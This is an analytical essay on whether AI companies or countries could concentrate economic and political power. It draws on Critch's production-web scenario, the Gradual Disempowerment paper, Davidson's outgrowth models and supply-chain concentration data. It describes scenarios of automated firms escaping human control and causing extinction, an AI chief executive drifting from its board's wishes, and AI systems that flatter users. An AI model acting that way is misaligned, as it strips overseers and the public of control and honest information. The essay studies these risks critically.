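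These Anthropic investors gave up votes but kept an unlimited claim on profits, whereas OpenAI's cap had limited how much its investors could earn. Investors seem much more willing to give up control than to accept a cap on their returns, though two companies are too few to prove a rule, and Anthropic sold its shares when demand was enormous. If that is right, a limit on who governs an AI company is more likely to survive than a limit on what its owners can earn.

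A company's bills can also put pressure on it to make a profit. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand before the offering. Founders whom no shareholder can outvote must still earn or borrow that money, and lenders can set conditions.

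### Restraint that depends on a few people

These structures may restrain shareholders only by concentrating control in someone else's hands. This is largely true at Anthropic. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust and the founders' company together elect every director. The trustees also choose their own successors. At OpenAI, a small board appoints the company's directors, nearly all of whom also sit on that board.

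Some limits are exceptions. OpenAI's cap would have restricted investors' gains without giving anyone extra votes, and a windfall clause would do the same. The conditions that California and Delaware imposed on OpenAI give a role to elected officials, who answer to voters. But OpenAI's cap no longer exists, nobody has adopted a windfall clause, and the states can mostly just monitor the company and sue.

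Concentrated control inside a company is also different from control over society. A vote by four of Anthropic's seven founders matters mainly to its shareholders and staff unless the company becomes economically dominant. Amodei, one of the founders, warned in January that a small, very rich group could steer government policy.

A reasonable argument for the arrangement is that managers who can't be voted out are freer to turn away business on principle, although Anthropic had already defied the Pentagon, a valuable customer, before its founders had any extra votes. But neither company's structure directly forbids spending money on political influence. OpenAI's directors must ignore profit only on "safety and security" issues, and the company has never publicly explained how far that phrase extends, including whether it covers lobbying against a safety law.

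A company free from shareholder pressure still faces pressure from competitors. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's registration statement to mean that the company would slow the development of its most advanced models only as part of an industry-wide effort.

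## Critch's scenario of companies that run without people

A company that limits automation while its competitors don't may lose business to them. If every company faces this pressure, competition could lead to an outcome that none of their owners wanted. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a story in which companies automate until they need no human workers or managers, and humanity eventually dies out, although nobody plans to seize power.

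The idea is older than Critch's story. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander imagined a battery company that replaces its inventor with a design program, its workers with robots and its chief executive with an algorithm. Each change raises profits, but the people replaced also had aims other than profit, which the company loses when they leave. Alexander uses "ascended economy" to mean a network of such companies that runs without people.

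Alexander also described a loop with no human customers. One company turns steel into mining robots, another uses mining robots to produce steel, and each sells to the other. They could keep expanding even if no person wanted steel or robots, though Alexander said he couldn't tell whether a real economy could form such a loop. An economist's reply, *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016), points out that steel comes from iron ore, so if people own the mines, the loop can't grow without their consent. This is true, but mine owners normally sell to whoever pays the most. Their consent is a safeguard only if they have a reason to refuse, and in Critch's story they have little reason to do so until it is too late.

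### From management software to a closed economy

Critch's story begins with several technology companies selling management assistants, which analyse a company's cash flow, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them and even settle disputes. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at various levels, sometimes including the chief executive.

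The most automated companies negotiate faster and handle more deals. They begin to trade heavily with one another in materials, property, construction and utilities, and do the same with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. One company develops software that can do engineering work. Within a few years, most of these companies have retired their human workers with generous packages and replaced them with software and robots. The resulting network, which Critch calls a "production web", can now operate with no input from anyone outside it.

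At this point people are materially better off, because the companies sell them a huge range of goods very cheaply. But the companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, and this leaves regulators without a useful paper trail. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them content. Courts offer little help, because antitrust law mainly covers harm to consumers, and consumers are getting low prices.

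The companies' goals are whatever patterns proved productive when the software was new, and these turn out to be incompatible with human survival. By the time people are sure of this, the companies' facilities are well defended and supply most basic needs, so nobody can shut them down. The companies no longer have to keep people content, and less and less of what they do benefits anyone. Eventually they use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

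The companies acquire resources first. They gain control over people only once people can't do without them. Market selection is enough to produce this outcome even if no company seeks control, because the companies that gather resources fastest grow at the expense of the others.

### Different routes to the same ending

Critch compares this process to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It makes little difference who walks in front. He calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that recovers from interruptions and doesn't depend on who performs each part. In the production web, competitive pressure keeps the process on course. To show this, he tells four versions of the story.

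| Version | What starts it | How banks and governments respond | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management first | Software that manages staff | Banks are too slow, and regulators lose the paper trail | Years |
| Engineering first | Software that writes code | As above | Years |
| Banks adapt | Software that manages staff | Some banks automate, and regulators demand detailed reports | Years |
| Automated organisations | Bargaining programs that trade in a new digital currency | Governments hesitate because the programs give away houses and food | Months |

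All four end with human extinction. The order in which managers and engineers lose their jobs matters little, because a company that has automated one of these jobs can still gain by automating the other. Machines handle the money whether the companies abandon the banks or the banks automate to keep their business.

The version in which banks adapt is the most relevant to political control. Regulators do their job, requiring companies to explain what they spend and how society benefits. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. When people later ask officials to shut the network down, the officials find that this would mean fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. The companies have gained control over governments without making campaign donations, which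 suggests that a company that can credibly move abroad may not need to lobby.

If Critch is right, fixing or closing one company achieves little, because another will take its place. He recommends reducing the competitive pressure and building AI systems whose goals don't involve pushing people aside. Rules for an entire industry may be easier to secure than restraint by one company.

The four versions illustrate this claim but aren't independent evidence for it, since Critch wrote them all to end the same way. One reader objected that Critch assumes companies always make the most efficient change available. Real companies, particularly large ones, can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers sometimes punish a change they dislike.

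### What it costs to serve people

The most useful criticism came from Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. Commenting on Critch's post, he accepted that competition would push companies to automate and reinvest most of what they earn, but he didn't see why the owners would end up with nothing.

A company whose AI does what its shareholders want can be just as automated as its competitors, trade with the same partners and produce just as cheaply. It can still pay its profits to the shareholders, who spend them on whatever they like. So while competition explains why the company produces so much, it doesn't explain why the proceeds would stop reaching people.

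Paying people does leave a company less to reinvest. To show how little this might matter, Christiano imagined an economy in which the average owner saves 99% of income and one owner saves only 95%. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he estimated, that owner's share of it has fallen by about half. If wealth simply grows in proportion to the savings rate, the loss is even smaller:

growth of the owner's wealth = 10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,900

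share kept = 6,900 / 10,000 = 69%

The owner has spent five times as large a fraction of income as everyone else and has still become 6,900 times richer. If serving people cost so much that the owner saved only half of their income, then by the same formula the owner would become about 100 times richer but keep only 1% of their original share.

Critch agreed that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but he worried about the burden of supervising the machines. In his account, an automated chief executive at first checks important decisions with the board. The board finds that these meetings slow the company down and tells the AI to stop asking. The AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would prefer that all companies kept the meetings, but a company that kept them alone would fall behind.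 Critch suggests that antitrust law makes it harder for the companies to reach an agreement. Under these conditions, he expects that organisations that plan only to acquire more resources will beat those that also care about other things, such as people's relationships with their children.

Christiano replied that an AI that keeps its board happy while drifting away from what the board really wants is a textbook alignment failure. He also asked why ruthless companies would outgrow owners who care about people but invest just as hard. Critch answered that such owners could most easily gain influence by copying the ruthless companies or buying shares in them. He added that companies with the same simple aim could easily cooperate. Christiano doubted this, because an American manufacturer that gave its methods away to Chinese competitors would lose money and shrink. Christiano seems to have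 the stronger argument here, since it is hard to see how market selection could favour companies that compete ruthlessly but also help each other generously.

The disagreement is about how hard it is to keep AI working for its owners. For Christiano to be right, paying people must take only a small part of a company's returns, and the AI must serve its owners faithfully without constant checks. For Critch to be right, supervision must be necessary and slow enough that companies lose business by doing it, and companies and governments must fail to agree on a minimum level of supervision that everyone keeps to. The boards in Critch's scenario lose nothing by skipping meetings if AI is trustworthy, but if it isn't, nobody will be able to order that everyone be fed, even though it would cost little.

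Another participant, Carl Shulman, thought governments would prevent the worst outcome. He argued that the leading powers already regulate companies over matters far less serious than extinction, and that honest AI advisers would warn their leaders of what was coming. Critch was less confident. He personally estimated at least a 10% chance that a race between two or more cultures to give up control of their technology would end in human extinction this century, so he was offering the story as a serious possibility rather than a forecast.

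Even if Christiano is right, his argument mainly covers people who own shares. Everyone else would depend on taxes, which he expects to move large sums from people who save to people who don't. So he answers the claim that humanity will die out well, but he doesn't rule out a small group of owners receiving most of the income.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this kind of argument from companies to culture and government. It argues that institutions serve people because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because institutions need people's work. The need for work is easy to overlook because no society has ever existed without it.

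In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share at about 60%, so the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. If AI takes over the work, most people would lose the wages that gave them a say in what companies produce. This shift could start before AI can do the work, because neither companies nor students have much reason to invest in skills that AI may soon replace. With fewer skilled people to hire, companies would have even more reason to automate.

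Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people grow richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks, like the owner who becomes 100 times richer but keeps only 1% of the original share. In the absolute case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities in a booming economy. The relative case could turn into the absolute one if land prices rise with the size of the economy. Land would then cost the owner 10,000 times more, and someone 100 times richer could buy only 1% as much of it as before.

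The paper's argument about culture is that ideas and customs have always needed human followers, so those that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can write, select and pass on material themselves, so an ideology that harms people might survive without healthy human followers. This is the most speculative part of the paper.

States need people to pay taxes, serve in the police and army, and apply the law. If AI filled these roles, a government could ignore its citizens at much lower risk.

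A government could keep AI companies in check by taxing them and supporting people who have lost their wages. *How to Count AIs*, which proposes that AI agents operate through legal entities of their own, takes this view and suggests concentrating the support on people who lose their jobs to automation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would only move the problem to the state, which would gain leverage over citizens because they would rely on it for income just when it stopped relying on them for revenue. Companies could meanwhile spend their growing wealth on influencing policy and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and use that influence to grow richer still.

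Kulveit and colleagues propose remedies that include human oversight of critical decisions, higher taxes on AI revenue and limits on what AI systems may own. They concede that all of these give up some of the value AI could create, and that the more a rule costs, the more companies gain by getting round it. A country that adopted such rules alone could also fall behind less cautious ones, as the stricter countries do in Critch's story. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

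### Does everyone lose power, or everyone but the owners?

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, accepts that human wages may disappear but doubts that all people would lose their influence. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he points out that unless AI systems own property, all income will go to the humans who own the capital, and they can have AI invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition from new copies might drive those wages down to running costs, and governments could tax whatever was left.

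Davidson therefore expects power to concentrate among a small number of people. He guesses that, if AI does what people want, everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This is an objection to *Gradual Disempowerment*, but it supports the broader argument that wealth could become political control. Davidson finds it much more convincing that markets would strip most people of influence while a few owners kept theirs. The owners wouldn't have to plan this, because competition could bring it about without them.

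Kulveit replied that formal ownership may give little real control. Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, collects money in the name of a king who has almost no say in how the government spends it. Another commenter answered that people at the top tend to notice when they are losing power and fight back, as English kings did. Charles I went to war with Parliament and was executed, and a later revolution removed James II.

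Kulveit's comparison fits small shareholders whose votes hardly count, such as Anthropic's, better than it fits kings. Small shareholders may also buy in late. A defender of the paper pointed out in 2025 that most Americans had no legal way to invest in the leading private AI companies. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, but only once it was enormously valuable. People who live on savings are also more exposed than people who live on wages. A worker who loses their savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses their pension may have nothing else, and so depends completely on the state to protect it.

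Davidson also asks how the few people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose power without noticing, even with truthful AI advisers. In the most plausible scenario he could construct, about 20 leading AI companies compete in several rival blocs, and customers come to prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant risks. People who insist on the truth use AI less and start fewer companies, so they become a shrinking minority. No AI in this scenario seeks power, but the scenario requires a great many people to prefer comfortable advice for a very long time.

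Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for including only feedback that makes matters worse, and for describing a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. People respond to what they expect, not only to what has happened, so workers who think AI will replace them may organise, strike or vote for a ban years before it could. Jedlička is right that the scenario includes too little opposition. But opposition can fail, and *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that governments could use AI to predict unrest and stop it early.

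Sienicki and Sienicki count a loss of power as permanent only when people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Handing decisions to machines isn't enough by itself, because people often delegate while keeping the ability to change the goals and the rules. In Critch's story, the board permanently loses control when it can no longer dismiss its automated chief executive without ruining the company, which may be long after it stopped holding the meetings.

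### How far the early steps have come

Critch's scenario requires that taking people out of decisions makes a company more competitive, not just that software helps managers. The evidence from 2026 is that this was not yet true of small new businesses. In Andon Labs' real-money test, all the businesses that agents ran alone lost money. But the test can't show how much work agents could do unaided in an established company, where staff can step in when something goes wrong.

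*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that workers will face competition from teams of people and AI before they face AI agents working alone. That would make the early stages slower and less visible than in Critch's story. A company could still have a manager responsible for every decision, while the managers approved nearly everything the software suggested.

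AI agents have already traded with each other in Andon Labs' vending simulations, but all of that trade depended on simulated customers buying drinks and snacks, so it was far from a closed loop.

The record low in the American labour share is weak evidence for Critch's scenario, since most of the recent decline came long before AI agents could run anything. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, and counting the major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. Either figure would test the scenario more directly than the labour share, which can fall for many reasons other than AI running companies.

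## Whether one AI company could outgrow the rest of the economy

In Critch's story, many companies crowd people out together, and it makes little difference which of them leads. Power could also concentrate if a single company or country grew faster than everyone else until it produced most of the world's output. It could do this without an army and without breaking any rule of trade. Davidson examines this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI. He deals mainly with countries, adds an appendix on companies, and says his conclusions are tentative.

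### A company that grows by 30% a year

Suppose a company produces 1% of world output and grows by 30% a year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3%. Each year its size relative to everyone else rises by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26:

company ÷ rest of the world after t years = (1/99) × (1.30/1.03)^t

The company produces half of world output after about 20 years and 99% after about 40. Nobody else gets poorer. By year 40 the rest of the world produces more than three times what it does now, but that is only 1% of world output.

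How long the gap in growth rates lasts matters much more than the company's starting size. A company a hundred times smaller, with about $11 billion of output a year, would need only 20 more years to reach half of total output. But if competitors catch up after ten years and everyone then grows at the same rate, the larger company's share stops rising at about 9%.

The calculation also assumes that the company's success does little for anyone else. If its products help its customers grow by 10% a year instead of 3%, it needs 27 or 28 years to reach half of world output, and if they grow by 20%, it needs 57. A tax that cut the company's growth from 30% to 15% would also delay the halfway point to about year 42. The formula doesn't account for the possibility that a government could break up or seize the company.

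After 40 years of such growth, the company would be about 36,000 times larger. A company that produced 99% of world output couldn't rely on sales to the other 1%, so by then it would have to own farms, mines and power stations and produce mostly for itself and its owners. It would resemble Alexander's loop of steel and mining robots, except that one company would own the whole loop.

### Growth that speeds up with size

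In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes stay the same. The US economy is about eight times as large as Britain's, and if both grew at the same rate, it would still be eight times as large in a century.

Davidson argues that AI able to do all mental and physical work could end this stability. A factory owner who keeps buying machines today eventually runs short of people to operate them. If machines can do the operating, an economy can turn its output into more labour, which produces more output, which pays for still more labour. Growth then speeds up as the economy expands. Davidson illustrates this with a formula in which Y₀ is an economy's starting size and k is a constant that is the same for every country:

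Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Under this formula, an economy's growth rate at any moment is k times its current size, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If k is 0.001, two economies of size 60 and 40 that don't trade start out growing at 6% and 4% a year. After ten years they have reached 150 and 67, and the larger one's share of the total has risen from 60% to 69%. Its share reaches 86% after 15 years and passes 99% before the end of year 17.

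Soon afterwards the formula gives infinite output, so it can only describe a period of acceleration that ends when the economy reaches a physical limit. Davidson says that for one country to take nearly everything, output would at some stage have to double every couple of years. He thinks output may eventually be able to double in weeks, but acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

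Trade changes the result, because countries that trade with one another grow as one economy. The United States has about a quarter of world output. If the other three-quarters formed a trading bloc, the bloc would be larger and would outgrow the United States. A country therefore needs more than half of world output for accelerating growth to increase its share.

Davidson thinks a lead in AI could let the United States produce more than the rest of the world combined. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. (Multiplying the ratio of US output to everyone else's by eight takes it from 1:3 to 8:3, which is a 73% share. Multiplying the current 25% share by eight would give an impossible 200%.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

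No country can make everything it needs, so leaving the world trading system would shrink any country's economy. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leading country would still produce more than half of world output, and if its economy doubled every year, it would soon make up the loss. It could also withdraw gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get trade terms that preserved its lead.

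The objection he takes most seriously is that others can copy the leader. A country at the frontier has to make each discovery itself, while those behind can borrow it. Borrowing helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States in the twentieth century. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Rivals can train their models on the answers of any AI they can pay to use, and take apart any robot or chip they can buy.

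Stopping this would require a government to block profitable sales by its own companies. Davidson thinks only a large and well-coordinated effort could succeed. He thinks such an effort would most likely come from a group of allies trying to outgrow authoritarian countries, or from a small group that had seized power in a coup.

Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so an American AI company might earn the most by telling workers in Germany how to convert an existing factory to make robots. Those robots, and the robots they built, would be in Germany. If only one company could sell such advice, it could charge a monopoly price and keep most of the gain, but if several competed, the factory's German owners might keep most of it.

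A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replied that leaks and spying happen at a human pace, so ideas would not leak 100 times faster if the leader's technology advanced at 100 times the normal speed. This reply is good on spying but weaker on trade, because a German factory that takes instructions from an American AI gets the new technology as fast as the AI can explain it.

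Members of a winning bloc might also fear for their own future. If 51 of 100 equal parties can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might prefer that no bloc break away. Davidson answers that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could prevent part of its economy from breaking away.

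### From the leading country to the leading company

A company would have to start from a much smaller economic base. In Davidson's scenario, it first gains a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by being the first to automate AI research, and then protects its lead by buying most of the world's AI chips. 80,000 Hours suggests that even a temporary monopoly could bring in trillions of dollars a year.

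The company would then control nearly all of the world's most capable mental labour, but output also requires machines, buildings and vehicles. The world has about $400 trillion of this physical capital, far too much for the company to buy. It would instead need equipment that could build more of itself, and would have to get ahead of everyone else before a competitor matched its AI.

Davidson supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of such equipment and has nine months left. If the stock doubles every month, it reaches $512 trillion by the end. However, he estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double after human-level AI. At that speed, the company would need nearly nine years to pass $400 trillion, even if nobody else built anything. He later added that faster doubling seems more plausible if AI has first improved itself far beyond the human level.

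One advantage a company has over a country is that its managers can refuse any sale that would help others catch up. But the government could stop the company, and would have strong national security reasons to, since a company with that much industry could build weapons. Davidson concludes that a company could plausibly outgrow the rest of the world but probably won't. His scenario depends on one company staying ahead in AI for months or years.

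### Whether the best AI model stays ahead

Economists and lawyers were already asking whether one company would win the AI market. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, wrote that the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly. A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two firms could:

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

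Training an AI model is expensive and answering one more question is cheap, so a second firm that trains its own model has to pay the largest expense again. More users also provide more data, which might improve the model and attract still more users. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) adds that monopolies and oligopolies already exist in parts of the AI supply chain.

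Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that training, though expensive, costs little relative to the size of the market. They use rough figures for OpenAI of $1 billion to train a model, $5 billion to run it and more than $10 billion in revenue. On these figures, one firm could serve everyone for $6 billion, while two firms that each trained a model would spend $7 billion between them. One firm is still cheaper, as the definition of a natural monopoly requires, but the market's revenue would more than cover the costs of both.

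A company willing to be slightly behind the leaders can also enter the market for much less. OpenAI spent over $100 million to train GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024, DeepSeek reported training a considerably better one for just over $5 million. Critics objected that this figure leaves out the research that made the low cost possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that others can now use DeepSeek's methods.

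One estimate is that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $125 million in two years. As of early 2026, the best freely available models are estimated to be about six months behind the frontier. This leaves the leading company only a short time to charge monopoly prices.

In their view, user data matters less than it did because developers now improve models mainly by having them attempt hard problems with checkable answers. Training too closely on what users like can make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when one of its models began to flatter people. Customers also differ in what they want, and some pay for two models because one is better at coding and the other at mathematics.

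The industry's history supports them. In 2017 Google had the money, the computers and the research breakthrough behind today's language models, but OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't* likewise finds no durable market power several years into the boom, and Barnett (2026) sees little basis for antitrust action at this stage.

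This is strong evidence against a monopoly that builds up gradually, but much weaker evidence against the sudden one in Davidson's scenario. A six-month delay matters more when progress is faster. If the leader's AI doubles in capability every year, a follower six months behind has about 71% of the leader's capability. If it doubles every month, the follower has about 1.6%. A leader advancing that quickly could also keep its best model private, so competitors would have nothing to copy.

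Goldstein and Salib would leave the industry's prices and quality unregulated for now, even if it turned out to be a natural monopoly. Nobody can predict which research will succeed, so they want many companies to place large bets, and they consider a short period of high profits a fair reward for the winner. This argument answers the usual complaint that monopolies charge too much for poor products, but it barely addresses political influence, which a company can want and afford without being a monopolist.

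In another possible future, AI companies are enormous but not especially profitable. World output grows by 10% a year and reaches $672 trillion by 2045. Four AI companies take in $10 trillion each, together 6% of the total, but competition holds their profit margins to about 1%, similar to a grocery chain's. Each makes a profit of $100 billion a year, roughly what Apple or Google can make today.

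If the profit margin were 30% instead, each company would make $3 trillion a year, but the profits of all four would still come to less than 2% of world output. A company could therefore be far richer than any today without coming close to outgrowing the rest of the economy. Goldstein and Salib call the companies in their scenario immensely powerful despite the thin margins, presumably because so much of the economy would run on their products.

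### Owners and everyone else

If AI companies keep little of the gain, most of it goes to others. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that after full automation it would go to the owners of capital in general, and increasingly to the richest of them. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns.

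They think Piketty was wrong about the past. Capital such as hammers needed workers to use it, so as owners accumulated more, each extra hammer earned less and wages rose. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies supports this view, finding that capital has not been a good substitute for labour in the US economy. If robots needed no workers, owners could keep adding them without driving down what each one earned, and capital's share of income, historically between 20% and 40% in rich countries, would rise towards 100%.

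Income would then be as unequal as wealth. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The highest recorded income coefficient for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect the income coefficient to rise above 0.75, because poorer Americans hold much of their wealth in ordinary houses, which would not help run an automated economy. The coefficient for shares in listed companies is well over 0.9.

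Differences in saving would widen the gap further. Suppose two families start with equal wealth, but one reinvests 90% of its investment income and the other reinvests 50%. At an interest rate of 5%, the first family would have about 1.8 times as much wealth as the second after 30 years. At 20%, which is conceivable in an economy of self-building machines, it would have about eight times as much. The rich may also get better returns, since the fastest-growing companies often stay private for years. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now.

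Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which has been to combine imported machines with underused workers. Natural resources would help only some of them, and probably not much, since payments for these resources make up about 5% of world income.

Trammell and Patel propose a steep, progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries. Taxing the rich would do less harm by discouraging work than it does now, because production would no longer depend on anyone's work. However, investors could move their money between countries much faster. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and puts all new earnings into one after the other raises its tax. At a 5% return, the low-tax country would hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade. At a 100% return, this would take less than a year. Citing Davidson, Trammell and Patel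 warn that a country that attracted enough capital this way might outgrow the others and become too strong for them to punish.

This argument depends entirely on full automation, as Trammell and Patel make clear. If some important work still needs people, that work could become very valuable, and labour's share of income could even rise. Goldstein and Salib expect competition to pass much of the gain to consumers through lower prices, and expect new wealth to reach small businesses too. But lower prices would be of limited use to people with neither wages nor savings.

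The spiral also depends on families or foundations continuing to save for generations. Heirs have often interrupted it by squandering fortunes, although Trammell and Patel expect trusts and AI managers to make squandering harder. A very unequal world could also have no dominant company. Thousands of rich investors could each own a little of every business, and those businesses could still compete. The investors would all want low taxes on capital, and that shared interest might give them great political influence, but none of them alone could cut off an essential supply.

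### From models down to minerals

Goldstein and Salib concede that a monopolist elsewhere in the AI supply chain could take the gains that model companies compete away. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of that supply chain, measures how likely this looks by applying one index to each layer. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index adds up the squares of all market shares:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … )

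On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures market concentration, a market split equally among four firms scores 2,500 and a monopoly scores 10,000. US regulators consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Akimitsu's scores, compiled in July 2026, rise steeply from AI models to the equipment and materials used to produce them.

| Layer | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
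| Use of AI models | 19% (largest provider) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three largest together) | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three largest together) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 |
| Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | 8,100 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

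Packaging joins a chip's processor to its memory. TSMC is a Taiwanese chipmaker, and ASML is a Dutch company whose machines etch circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Akimitsu gives no index for AI chips, but reports that one firm supplies about 86% of them. The square of that share is about 7,400, before counting other firms.

The figure for models probably makes that market look more competitive than it is. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many companies' models, so it mostly counts customers who shop around. It leaves out the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT directly. Akimitsu calls it a proxy and a snapshot. Another measure, based on which organisations produce frontier models, is lower still, at around 490 in 2025.

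Two countries could dominate AI even if no company does. The index looks very different when models are counted by country, rising from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, although the latest figure covers only 23 models. China and the United States make nearly all of the models, and Chinese models that anyone can download accounted for about 66% of OpenRouter's traffic in July.

A high index does not by itself make an owner rich. Gallium, for example, is a tiny part of a chip's cost. If it made up a thousandth of the total, a tenfold rise in its price would add less than 1% to the cost of the chip. China could earn little by charging more for gallium, but it could stop chip production by withholding it. China began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

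The gallium monopoly also has little to do with geology. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing the metal when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared. Plants that already process aluminium and zinc ores could recover about five times the world's current gallium output if their owners installed the equipment. That would take years but wouldn't require a scientific breakthrough. Competing with ASML would be much harder, since no other company makes comparable machines.

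Chips are the layer most likely to support economic dominance, because they are hard to replace and make up a large part of AI's cost. Every AI company needs them, so whoever controlled the supply could charge high prices or decide which companies could expand. A model company that bought most of the chips could hold back competitors with the same know-how, which is why Davidson's scenario includes this step. LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* points to a similar danger in cloud computing, where a firm that owns both data centres and AI models could favour its own models over its customers'.

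Owning several layers can also increase competition. Goldstein and Salib note that Google is challenging Nvidia's near-monopoly by making its own AI chips. AMD and Intel are trying to enter the same market. The chip industry's profits have attracted competitors, though so far they have not taken much of Nvidia's business.

No company controls the whole AI supply chain. A chip designer depends on TSMC for packaging, TSMC needs ASML's machines, and all of them need minerals that China refines. Any of these suppliers could withhold what the others need, so it would be hard for one of them to keep most of the gains for long. Governments can combine control over several parts of the chain more easily than a company can. The United States already restricts exports of AI chips, and together with allies that make the chips and the machines behind them, it could deny rivals much of the computing power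 they need. A country or an alliance is therefore more likely than a company to outgrow the rest of the world, and a company that tried would probably need a government's help.

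## Oil states and governments that would live on AI revenue

A country that led the world in AI could become enormously rich without needing most of its people to work. Some oil-producing countries are already in a similar position, and several neglect their citizens badly. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AI could lead governments everywhere to do the same. A state that lived on money from AI companies would lose much of its reason to invest in its people.

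### Why governments pay for schools

Drago and Laine argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money, as workers or taxpayers, and because they can threaten an organisation's hold on power by voting or revolting. Silicon Valley companies gave programmers free meals and laundry because programmers were valuable and could leave. Governments build schools and roads partly because educated workers with good transport earn more and so pay more tax.

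Leaving out interest, a government makes money by training a worker if:

tax rate × rise in yearly earnings × years of work > cost of the training

Suppose a government spends $10,000 on training that raises a worker's earnings by $2,000 a year for 40 years. If it taxes the increase at 30%, it gets back $24,000. If AI does similar work so cheaply that the training adds only $500 a year, the government gets back $6,000, which is $4,000 less than it spent. It might still pay for the training, but it would need a reason other than revenue.

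Drago and Laine expect employers to stop hiring juniors first, then to lay off more senior staff as AI improves. As work lost its value, the state would come to rely on taxing AI companies and the businesses that use their products. Jobs that people want humans to do wouldn't prevent this. Parents may still prefer a human teacher, but the government would have less reason to fund the school.

They think this dependence would be worse than dependence on oil, because AI doesn't run out and could eventually do the work of soldiers and officials. An oil state has a reason to develop other industries before its oil runs out, and even a very rich one needs people to do those jobs.

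### The theory of the rentier state

Economists use "rent" for income from owning something scarce, beyond what it costs to produce. A rentier state funds itself with such income instead of taxing its people. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) cites a stricter definition by Hazem Beblawi, in which foreigners pay the rent, the state receives it directly, and only a few people work to produce it.

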